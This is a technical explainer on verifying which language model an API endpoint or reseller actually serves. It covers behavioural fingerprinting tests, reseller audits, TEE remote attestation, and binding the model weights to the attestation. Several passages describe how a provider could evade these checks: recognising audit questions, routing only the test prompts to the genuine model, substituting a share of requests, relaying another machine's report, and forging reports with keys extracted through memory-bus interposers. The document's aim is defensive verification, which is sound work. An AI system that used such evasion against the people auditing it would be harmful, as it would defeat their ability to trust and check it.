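For batches of 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8. If a provider substitutes another model 10% of the time, about 20 answers in such a batch come from that model, so the auditor can miss more than half of them and still flag the endpoint.

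Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial APIs for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and six possible substitutes. They tested short and long answers separately. On 26 endpoints that they classed as ordinary and honest, partly from the providers' own descriptions, their test had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.069. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, its power (the probability of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. The model equality test, adapted to accept the same range of settings, had zero power on short answers at 10% substitution.

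These figures depend heavily on which configurations the auditor accepts. If the accepted range had left out settings that penalise repetition, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. One provider openly added a system prompt that the range didn't cover, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of audits of short answers and 99% of audits of long ones. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the claimed models. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the test's power never rose above 0.07, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. The audits simulated substitution by mixing responses from known models.

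This method requires access to the claimed model's weights, so the analyst can't use it to check whether her reseller is serving GPT-6 Sol.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Fang and colleagues' own method requires only API access to a reference model, so it works for closed models too. Different models mostly agree about common facts, and a single model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. But a model answers some moderately obscure questions the same way each time, often wrongly. For instance, it might always give the length of a minor bridge as 212 metres when the bridge is 187 metres long. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistake, so the wrong answer helps identify the model that gave it.

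The auditor uses the reference model to generate such facts and keeps the questions that it answers consistently when the prompt or settings change. She then repeats these questions and measures how often the model's new answers differ from its stored ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, they differed on 4.3% of 681 questions. Finally, she asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and tests whether its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often. They differed on 47.9% of the questions for one reseller's "Claude Opus 4.6" and on 4.3% for another's.

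In controlled tests on 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions by a model that was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials on honest endpoints, or in 28 later trials on an expanded set of models. If the trials were independent, zero false alarms in 44 trials is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

### One-word answers and changes over time

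Bruckner uses even simpler questions, asking in four languages for random numbers, colours, animals, cities and coin flips, and keeping the one-word answers. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

Across 165 models, this method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that the false alarm rate and the miss rate were both 7.3% at the threshold where they were equal. At that threshold, if one in ten of the endpoints an auditor checked were substituting models, about four in ten of those she flagged would be honest. The error rate also comes from comparing two halves of the same set of answers. Accuracy was lower when the reference came from a different provider than the endpoint, as it does for the analyst. Bruckner excluded models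 that always reason before they answer, including some flagship models, because reasoning changes the distribution of answers.

An auditor without a trusted reference can still check whether an endpoint has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint the same prompts every few hours. It converts the answers into lists of numbers and uses a permutation test to compare them with the endpoint's earlier answers. When the evidence accumulated over successive rounds crosses a threshold, the system records a change and uses the new behaviour as its baseline.

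The team tested the system on an endpoint they ran themselves by changing the model's family, version, serving software, precision or temperature. The system detected each of the first four changes in the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In December 2025 the system recorded a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open models. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct but the cause was harmless. This method can't confirm a model's identity, because a reseller that had served the wrong model from the first day would look stable.

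The methods differ in what the auditor must already have:

| Method | What the answers are compared with | Size of one audit | Reported cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | 200 or 250 answers | Under $1 |
| Mei and colleagues | Probabilities from the model's weights, run locally | 200 answers | Under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor |
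| Fang and colleagues | Stored answers from a trusted endpoint | 105 to 681 short questions | At most $0.24 for the first 16 models, $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Bruckner | Answers from a trusted endpoint | 240 one-word answers | At most a few cents |
| Leshin and colleagues | The same endpoint's earlier answers | 800 short requests | Not reported |

### What audits of resellers have found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at a discount or in countries where the provider doesn't offer them, and don't disclose where their answers come from. Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects in papers from two 2024 research conferences whose code called a language model's API, and 21 of them used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such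 services in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. A low score shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official model's performance, but the researchers count it as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. They say that even a match supports that conclusion without proving it.

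Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six other platforms, and six of the seven claimed to serve a Claude model. At seven platforms that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, they flagged the cheap version at five and the expensive version at one. Cost-cutting would explain this pattern, though a cheap version could also come through a different legitimate cloud service.

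The two audits covered different services and models and used different tests, and neither sampled resellers at random, so the analyst can't use them to estimate how likely her own reseller is to be substituting models. But they show that the possibility is serious enough to justify an audit that costs less than a dollar.

### Evading the test

A provider can most easily recognise an audit, and answer it with the genuine model, if the test questions are published. Bruckner argues that an auditor can ask for a random colour or city in countless ways, so a provider can't list them all, but he hasn't yet tested whether rewording changes the fingerprint. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference and have a cheap model rewrite them in other formats. They acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against a reseller that recognises every question.

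A reseller might pass an audit without recognising it. Short factual questions cost little to answer, so if the reseller sent those to the genuine model and long coding tasks to a cheap one, it would keep most of its savings and could pass Fang and colleagues' test or Bruckner's. Mei and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this because it works on ordinary requests, including code. An operator could in principle apply it to answers she has already received, if the claimed model's weights are public.

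A provider can also send a small, random share of requests to a substitute model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantized copy. When the copy wrote only 20% of the answers, the model equality test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest endpoint. Tests from 2026 do better when the substitute is a different model. Fang and colleagues estimate that two rounds of questions would catch a budget substitute 95% of the time if it handled at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same class as the claimed model, the share would have to be at least 22% to 55%.

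Cai and colleagues argue mainly that tests on text alone are unreliable when the substitution is subtle. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized copies, and accuracy stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing. Similar classifiers are about 98% accurate on unrelated models. On smaller models, the model equality test detected quantized copies less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues reported a median detection rate of 77.4%, but that median covered watermarking as well as several levels of precision. Cai and colleagues had better results with log probabilities, the likelihoods that some APIs return with each token. But many providers don't return them, and a dishonest provider can stop doing so. They therefore look to hardware for a stronger guarantee.

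The newer methods have not refuted this argument. Mei and colleagues include some quantized versions among their legitimate configurations, so their test is designed to let those versions pass. The test therefore suits an operator who only wants to know that no other model is answering, but not one who is paying for full precision. Mei and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Jiahao Zhang and colleagues, which shows that a provider can spoof fingerprints.

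A determined provider can defeat these tests, but it must build a filter, keep the genuine model available and accept smaller savings. A careless reseller that sends every request to a cheaper model will probably fail them.

### Past answers, closed models and untested permissions

A clean result applies only to the answers that the auditor collected. A reseller that passes can switch models the next day, or may already treat other accounts differently. The analyst also can't use these tests to tell which model wrote a particular answer. If she flags an endpoint that substitutes another model 10% of the time, the genuine model still wrote 90% of the answers, and she can't tell whether the report on her company's flaw is one of them.

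For a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol, she also needs reference answers. The natural source is OpenAI's own API, which the reseller's customers in unsupported countries can't use. She would have to collect the answers again after each update, since the model's behaviour can change even if the reseller hasn't substituted another model. More seriously, nobody outside OpenAI has an independent copy of the weights, so she can check whether the reseller serves what OpenAI serves, but not whether OpenAI serves the model it names.

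These tests don't identify her access tier. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so they would presumably give the same answers to questions about bridges or random numbers. Harmless questions also don't normally trigger the classifiers that pass security requests to a weaker model, so an endpoint could match Fable 5.2 on every test question and still send her exploit analysis to Opus 4.8. The tests don't reveal her session permissions either, because being able to delete the production database doesn't change which random numbers an agent names.

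## How hardware attestation identifies a running system

Testing a model's answers can reveal that another model has been substituted, but it can't show what software a machine is running. Some processors can sign a record of the software that started in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Checking such a record over a network is called remote attestation.

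Chip makers built TEEs mainly to keep data secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties to a typical AI computation: the model's owner, the user and the company that runs the machines. The owner wants to keep the weights secret and the user wants to keep the prompts secret, each without having to trust the other two. Since nobody can safely send a secret to an unknown program, the system also has to prove which program will receive it. An operator can use that proof to identify a deployment, even if she has no secrets to protect.

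Suppose the analyst's company moves some of its code review to an open-weight model hosted by a provider that offers attestation. The provider's servers use SEV-SNP, an AMD technology that turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE. Virtual machines are simulated computers that let several customers share one server. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read and change everything inside them. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and detects tampering. The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off.

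### Who vouches for what

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a vocabulary for attestation on any kind of hardware. Five of their roles apply to the analyst's session:

| Role | Task | In the analyst's session |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The provider's server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | A program on her machine, or an outside service |
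| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to decide whether to proceed | Her client software |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | AMD for the processor, Nvidia for the graphics chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | Whoever publishes the software release |

In the background-check model, the server sends its raw evidence to the relying party, which has a verifier check it. In the passport model, the server has a verifier check its evidence in advance, then shows the signed result to each relying party.

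Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that uses both. On AMD servers, a program in the customer's own environment sends a fresh nonce and checks the processor's evidence. On Intel servers, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The customer already has to trust Intel as the chip's maker, so this service does not add another company to trust. On AMD servers, the customer still relies on an outside service run by Nvidia to check the graphics chip.

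### From start-up to a signed report

A typical SEV-SNP attestation goes as follows:

1. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial memory, one page (a small block of memory) at a time. AMD's secure processor, a separate small processor on the same chip, measures each page. These pages contain the firmware, the Linux kernel, the files needed for start-up, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state.
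2. The software starts and generates a pair of cryptographic keys inside the TEE.
3. The analyst's client connects and sends a nonce.
4. The software requests a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data, which can include the nonce. The secure processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings, and signs everything.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it.
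6. The verifier compares the contents with the reference values and the client's policy.

A single measurement can cover every page because the secure processor updates a running value as it adds each page. In a simplified version, the value starts at 0, and each step multiplies it by 3 and adds the page's number. Pages 5, 8 and 2 would give 5, then 23, then 71. If the hypervisor swapped the first two pages, the values would be 8, 29 and 89. The secure processor instead uses the hash function SHA-384 and includes each page's address and type, so changing one byte or loading the same page at another address changes the final measurement.

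In step 5, the verifier follows a chain of signatures. A key unique to the chip signed the report, AMD's key for that family of processors signed the chip key's certificate, and AMD's root key signed the family key's certificate. The verifier needs its own trusted copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one. The verifier should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

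A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. Anyone who rents such a server can get a valid report for any software, so a client that skips step 6 learns almost nothing about the deployment.

### Forwarding another machine's report

Suppose the analyst reaches the attested model through a reseller, whose own machine runs a cheaper model. If the report contains only a measurement and a nonce, the reseller can carry out a relay attack:

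1. The analyst's client opens an encrypted connection to the reseller's machine and sends the nonce 739,114.
2. The reseller's machine passes the nonce to the genuine machine.
3. The genuine machine returns a signed report with the correct measurement and the nonce.
4. The reseller's machine forwards the report, which passes every check.
5. The client sends the analyst's code over the connection it opened in step 1, and the cheaper model answers.

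The report is accurate, but it describes a machine that the analyst isn't connected to.

Key binding prevents this. The measured software on the genuine machine puts a hash of its public key in the report, next to the nonce. (A 32-byte hash and a 32-byte nonce exactly fill the 64 bytes.) The client then accepts the report only if its connection uses that key. The reseller could respond in four ways:

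- It could use its own key, but the hash in the report wouldn't match.
- It could present the genuine machine's public key, but it couldn't complete the connection, because the private key never leaves the genuine machine's TEE.
- It could ask the genuine machine for a report containing the reseller's key, but the measured software only puts its own key in reports.
- It could forward the encrypted traffic unopened, in which case the genuine machine would answer.

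The third defence depends on the software being well written. Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software before it requests a report could make it put the attacker's key in that report.

An intermediary can still handle tasks such as logins and billing under key binding. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in TEEs, offers an option that encrypts the body of each request and answer directly to an attested key but leaves the headers readable. A reseller could then do its work without being able to read the analyst's code or change the answers unnoticed.

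The key belongs to one machine, which may pass the request on to another. Tinfoil's client verifies the attestation of a router, and the router verifies the attestation of the model's server before forwarding anything to it. The router's program includes a list that ties each model to one code repository, so the router's measurement covers the list. The router looks up the latest release in that repository and uses only servers whose measurements match it. Because the analyst's client has checked the router's program, it doesn't have to check the model's server itself.

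### Why the graphics chip needs its own attestation

Large models do most of their computation on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor (CPU). Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that prompts and weights must pass between the two, and that a GPU's debugging features, such as memory dumps, could bypass the CPU's protection. A report from the CPU alone could therefore be correct even if the machine's owner were reading the prompts on the GPU or interfering with the computation there.

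Attesting only the GPU wouldn't be enough either. According to Intel, a GPU isn't a complete TEE on its own and relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The two exchange keys and encrypt the data that passes between them.

At Tinfoil, the software in the virtual machine checks each Nvidia GPU during start-up and stops if the check fails. The client therefore needs to verify only the CPU's report, which includes a measurement of that software. In Cohere's system, the verifier checks evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. It confirms that the GPU started with debugging disabled and its protected mode active, and compares the GPU's firmware and driver with reference values signed by Nvidia.

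Outsiders know less about the GPU's side of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) worked out parts of the design by auditing and instrumenting Nvidia's software, because Nvidia's documentation of them is sparse. Very large models also run across many GPUs, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats the security of the connections between them as out of scope.

### Debug mode and outdated firmware

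A machine in debug mode can produce a report with a genuine signature and the correct measurement. Debug mode lets developers inspect a virtual machine while testing it, and it allows the hypervisor to read and alter the protected memory. The owner could then copy the private key that the report binds to the session, and the relay attack would work again. The chip includes the debug setting in the report, so the verifier can reject any machine that has debug mode switched on.

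Old firmware may contain known flaws that break the TEE's isolation. The report lists the firmware versions, and the verifier should set a minimum. A machine with old firmware can't just report a newer version, because AMD derives the chip's signing key from the version and a secret stored in the chip. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the chip hashes the secret repeatedly, and older versions get values that have been hashed more times. Firmware at version 10 can hash its value once more to get the one for version 9, but it can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 11.

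This method depends on keeping the stored secret hidden, but Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan, using only software. They needed full control of the server and the ability to rewrite its firmware. They used a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, to run their own program on the secure processor. The chip stores the secret in 256 fuses, and AMD had blocked programs from reading the fuses but not from writing to them. One of the two methods they describe sets the bits to 1 one at a time, restarting the machine after each. The key that the chip derives from the secret changes only if the bit had been 0.

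An attacker with this secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so setting a minimum version no longer helps. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But AMD introduced the versioned keys to stop a flaw in old firmware from compromising reports about newer firmware, and they fail to do this on Milan processors. A cautious verifier could reject all Milan processors, since the report includes the processor's family and model.

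### Learning what a measurement stands for

An SEV-SNP measurement is a 96-character string that is useful to the analyst only if she knows which software produces it. If she learns the right value only from the provider, she is again relying on the provider's word.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets identical files. An outsider can download the code, build it, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. The provider has to be careful, because a timestamp in one file or a component whose version isn't fixed changes the measurement.

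Tinfoil combines reproducible builds with a public log. It lists the hashes of its firmware, system image and model weights in a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. For each release, an automated job on GitHub builds the software, calculates the expected measurements and signs them. The job then records them in the log, which is run by Sigstore, a public service for signing software. Entries cannot be removed from the log. Tinfoil's client fetches the signed measurements and compares them with the server's report before it sends any prompt.

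Without a log, a provider could publish harmless code for everyone and give one customer reference values for a different build. The log doesn't prevent this, but the provider would have to record the different build where anyone could find it. Someone still has to check the log, and someone has to rebuild the software occasionally, because otherwise everyone is relying on GitHub to have run the build job correctly.

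Every update changes the measurement, so clients need new reference values each time. To avoid this on AMD chips, the software's owner can sign the expected measurement before launch, and the chip will not start anything else. The report then contains a hash of the owner's key, and a verifier can accept any release signed with that key. This means trusting the owner's judgement about every future release instead of checking each one.

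Reproducible builds help outsiders only if they can get the source code. Asad and colleagues note that attestation of closed software proves that a particular program is running, but not that it does what its vendor claims. A provider that keeps its serving software secret could let an independent auditor inspect the software and publish the approved measurement. The analyst would then have to rely on the auditor.

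### The memory attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 required physical access to the machine and used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both as attacks on SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, in third-generation Xeon processors.

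Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker access protected contents. An earlier attack, BadRAM, did this by making a memory module report twice its real size. AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses at start-up, and attestation reports now show whether the machine completed it. According to Shen and Qin, Battering RAM gets past such checks because its interposer creates the duplicates while the machine is running.

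WireTap passively records encrypted data travelling to and from memory and builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents. The same researchers extended it to newer DDR5 memory in October 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

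TEE.fail works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result. When the processor signs something, it works through a secret one-time number in small pieces, using each piece to pick an entry from a table in memory. An attacker who matches the encrypted entries to the table learns the pieces, and can then calculate the signing key from the whole number and the signature. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to obtain an Intel attestation key, on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They also had to modify the machine's operating system, which its owner can easily do.

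With that key, they could forge reports for both of Intel's TEEs. They also used a relay attack to present the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, and passed the check while running their workloads with no TEE protection. The relay worked because they could forge the CPU evidence that should have tied the GPU to the machine.

On AMD's newest processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. These weren't AMD's own attestation keys, but if a server's report is bound to such a key, an attacker who extracts it could impersonate the server without forging a report.

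Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors.

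### What a leaked attestation key permits

Anyone who has a leaked attestation key can sign a report that contains any measurement, nonce and session key, and that says debugging is off and the firmware is current. The analyst's client would accept the report, but any model could be answering, on an ordinary machine whose owner can read her code. The chip maker can revoke the key's certificate, but only after learning of the leak.

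The key also works away from the machine it came from, so a dishonest reseller could buy one suitable server, extract the key at its own premises and use it to sign reports for all its other machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, argues that a data centre's guards and locks are the only protection against an attack that it estimates takes 15 minutes on site, but the reseller wouldn't need to get past them.

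A client can defend against this by accepting only chips it knows are in a secure place. Birkholz and colleagues described trusting only specific devices for this reason before the 2025 attacks. Several blockchain projects have been adding lists of accepted chips or checks on a machine's location, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure clients that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. AMD's reports can identify the chip, but some cloud companies prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using, and AMD gives them an alternative signing key that hides it.

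The value of a report to the analyst therefore depends partly on who owns the machine. If her provider rents servers from a large cloud company, and her client can confirm that the report comes from one of them, the provider would need help from inside the data centre to cheat. A reseller with its own hardware could cheat with only $1,000 and some skill. Even that takes much more money and effort than editing a model's name in a response, so attestation would still stop most careless substitution.

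### Known software on genuine hardware

If the chip's keys are safe and every check passes, the analyst knows that a particular set of software started on genuine hardware and that her connection ends inside that system. The nonce shows that the report is recent, but the measurement dates from start-up, which may have been months earlier. An intruder who broke into the system after start-up would not have changed the measurement.

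The launch measurement also leaves out some of what a machine reads as it starts. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues on one omission, the ACPI tables, in which the host describes its hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs, so a malicious host could use them to insert its own code into the kernel.

The measurement also excludes anything the server loads later, such as files from a disk or code from the network. If the provider keeps the system prompt or safeguard settings in a database and changes them while the server runs, the report won't show the change. The report doesn't cover the analyst's session permissions either, most of which depend on her laptop and her company's cloud accounts.

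Measured software can extend the guarantee by checking what it loads. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which each stage of start-up measures the next one before running it. Tinfoil puts the hash of its configuration file in the kernel's command line, which the processor measures, and the start-up software checks the file on disk against that hash. The file contains a commitment to the model's weights, which the server loads only after it starts.

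## Tying the model's weights to the attestation

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. Two servers running identical software serve different models if they load different weights. An ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights because a server reads them from disk after it has started. Suppose the analyst's provider advertises Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. If the provider put a smaller model's files on the disk instead, her client could check every measurement without detecting the substitution.

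The security firm Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp feature that runs AI on private messages inside TEEs. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. The weights are the most important input to measure when verifying which model is answering.

A provider could build the weights into the system image, so that one measurement covers everything. Tinfoil (2026) prefers to keep one image for many models, so it has the processor measure two small things: a commitment to the weights, and the code that will later check the weights against it.

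### Hashing a model in pieces

A single hash can commit to all the weights, but the server would have to read the whole model before it could verify any part of it. The machine's owner could also change the weights on disk after the server checks them and before it loads them. A Merkle tree lets the server check the weights in small pieces as it reads them.

Suppose a file has four blocks whose hashes are 5, 8, 2 and 6. In this simplified version, we combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and adding the right one. The first pair gives 23 and the second gives 12. Combining those gives 81, the root hash, which is the commitment to the whole file.

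To check only the third block, the server hashes it and gets 2. It also needs the fourth block's hash, 6, and the first pair's result, 23, both of which it can store on the same untrusted disk. It combines 2 and 6 to get 12, then 23 and 12 to get 81, which matches the root. If someone has swapped the block for one whose hash is 4, the server gets 18 and then 87, and rejects it. An attacker could defeat this toy formula by also changing the stored 6 to 0, which brings the result back to 81. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

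The Linux kernel has a component called dm-verity that uses such a tree to check a disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, it typically works with blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 of them, and each node of the tree has 128 branches instead of two. For a model of 140 GB (140 billion bytes), this gives:

| Level | Number of 4,096-byte blocks |
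|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 2,087 |
| Next level | 17 |
| Top | 1 |

The hash of the top block is the root hash. The tree has four levels of hash blocks, so the kernel can check any data block by calculating at most five hashes. With two branches per node, the tree would have 26 levels.

The 269,134 hash blocks take up about 1.10 GB, or 0.79% of the model's size. The proportion is nearly the same for any large model. Each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash, which adds 1/128, or 0.78%. Each further level of hashes adds 1/128 of the level before it, for a total of about 1/127. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on models from 549 MB to 554 GB.

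### Modelwrap's three steps

Modelwrap is Tinfoil's open-source tool for applying dm-verity to a model's weights. It works as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact revision of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. It packs the files into a read-only disk image, builds the hash tree and outputs the root hash.
2. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the server's measured configuration file, so the processor's measurement indirectly covers every weight.
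3. When the serving software reads the weights, dm-verity checks each block against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, the read fails and the software never receives the data.

The attestation report therefore shows that the system can't read anything from that disk except the committed files. The serving software needs no changes, because the kernel checks the files. Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013.

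Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives a sample configuration entry for Gemma 4 31B, which lists the Hugging Face revision and a root hash beginning 0900ca6b. An outsider can recompute the commitment by downloading that revision and running Modelwrap, then compare the result with the listed hash. The packed model is about 63 GB, so the analyst may prefer to rely on someone else's check, and one trustworthy person per revision is enough.

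The tool has to produce exactly the same bytes each time, so it runs fixed versions of its components in a container (Tinfoil, *Modelwrap*, 2026). It also mixes the model's name and revision into every hash, so identical weights published under another name would have a different root hash. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the weights differ.

An auditor should check the dm-verity settings even when the root hash is correct. One option logs corrupted blocks but still lets the software read them. Another checks each block only on the first read, so it misses tampering while the machine is running.

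In Tinfoil's example, the command that starts the serving software sets the folder the model is loaded from and, separately, the name the server will report. These don't have to match, so a server could load one model from a verified disk and report the name of another. Some serving software can also reduce the weights' precision as it loads them. The command is in the measured configuration file, so a provider can't change it unnoticed, but someone still has to read it to check what it does.

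The main drawback of verification is slower loading. In Tinfoil's own tests, loading a model from a fast solid-state drive, with nothing already in memory, took about 80% longer. Loading usually happens once, at start-up, and the model then runs from the graphics chip's memory at full speed. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to make such reads roughly 35% faster. Each model also needs packing only once, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2.

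### Signed model files

Modelwrap ties a server to a revision on Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that Google made that revision. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing on such a site indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended. They propose that developers sign a model during training and that everyone who uses it check the signature.

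*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for signing models. The format lists the hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and adds one signature over the whole list. NVIDIA signs models in this format just before publishing them in its catalogue.

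A developer can sign a model through Sigstore, the public signing service that Tinfoil also uses for its software. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system gets a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of the developer or the system. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, where a company can notice if a rogue employee has released a model in its name.

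A valid signature proves where the files being checked came from, but not which files a server is using. The analyst's provider could download a signed copy of Gemma, verify it and then serve a cheaper model. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature each time the model is used, but the provider would do the checking, and the analyst would have to trust its report.

Running the signature check inside a TEE isn't enough either. Tinfoil points out that a malicious hypervisor could supply the genuine files when the software verifies the signature and different files when the software loads the model. Modelwrap prevents this by using dm-verity to check every block that the software reads.

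An auditor could combine the two methods by verifying the publisher's signature on the files, packing them with Modelwrap and comparing the root hash with the one in the server's configuration. The signature would tie the weights to the publisher, and the attestation would tie them to the machine.

### Commitments to closed weights

A provider can commit to weights without publishing them. Modelwrap can pack and encrypt a private model, and the model's owner can release the key only to a server that has passed attestation. Tinfoil hosts the model without being able to read it, and customers see the root hash in the server's attested configuration.

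Suppose OpenAI offered this for GPT-6 Sol. If the analyst's client found the same root hash on Monday and Friday, she would know that both servers were set up to load the same weights. A different hash on Friday would mean that OpenAI had changed either the weights or the way it packed them.

But she can't tell whether 3fa1 is the root hash of GPT-6 Sol. For an open model, she could compute the root hash from the published files. Only OpenAI has the files for GPT-6 Sol, so she has to trust OpenAI that the hash belongs to that model. If OpenAI had packaged a smaller model under that name from the first day, the hash would be just as stable.

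The commitment would still restrict what OpenAI could do. If it published one root hash for each model name, it couldn't switch to a cheaper model at busy times, or for some customers, without their clients detecting a different hash. A provider might have good reasons to use several hashes, such as one for each level of precision, but it would have to publish them all.

If the root hash changed, the analyst would also know that her reference answers for a closed model may be out of date. An outside auditor with access to the weights could evaluate the model, compute the root hash and publish the hash with the evaluation results. The analyst would then rely on the auditor to link the hash to the model's name.

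### What live services attest

Most services that offer attested AI mainly want to prove that they can't read their customers' prompts, which is separate from proving which model is running. *Teep* (13rac1, 2026) describes a program that checks several of these services on up to 42 points, only one of which is whether the attestation proves specific weights by their hash. The public registry in *Is private inference real yet?*, which amiller updates daily with automated tests, has no column for weights.

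Tinfoil attests the weights through Modelwrap. In May 2026, amiller's registry gave Tinfoil the higher of the two ratings it had assigned, based on an audit. But the automated tests recorded gaps for every Tinfoil model on the list, in some cases because they couldn't connect.

NEAR AI runs models in virtual machines protected by TDX, Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP. NEAR AI (2026) says that since August 2026, Intel's attestation service has also checked the evidence and issued a signed token. The token shows that the protected environment is genuine, but not which weights it has loaded. The instructions for NEAR AI's own verification tool list "Model Hash" among the things it verifies, but the steps they describe check the hardware, the keys and a file that lists the machine's containers (packaged programs). Those steps would identify the weights only if a container included them or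 checked their hash.

On 5 May 2026, a client program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and detected that a Qwen model had replaced it. According to amiller, the client detected this by comparing the model's name with the one it had requested. NEAR AI may have redirected an old name to a newer model, but a client that checked only for genuine hardware would presumably have accepted the answer. According to the registry, NEAR AI's gateway also had no list of approved software at the time, so it would forward requests to any up-to-date TDX machine, whatever software that machine was running.

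Brave, which makes a web browser, uses NEAR AI for its assistant, Leo. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* describes a trial with DeepSeek V3.1 in the browser's test version. Brave checks the attestation itself and shows the user a green label. Brave says the attestation includes a hash of the loaded model, but the check it describes confirms that the Nvidia hardware is genuine and that the server runs a specific version of NEAR AI's software.

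The label is useful if the user trusts Brave more than she trusts NEAR AI. But it is still a claim to her, because she sees only the result of someone else's check. Brave plans to move the check into the browser, where users could repeat it themselves.

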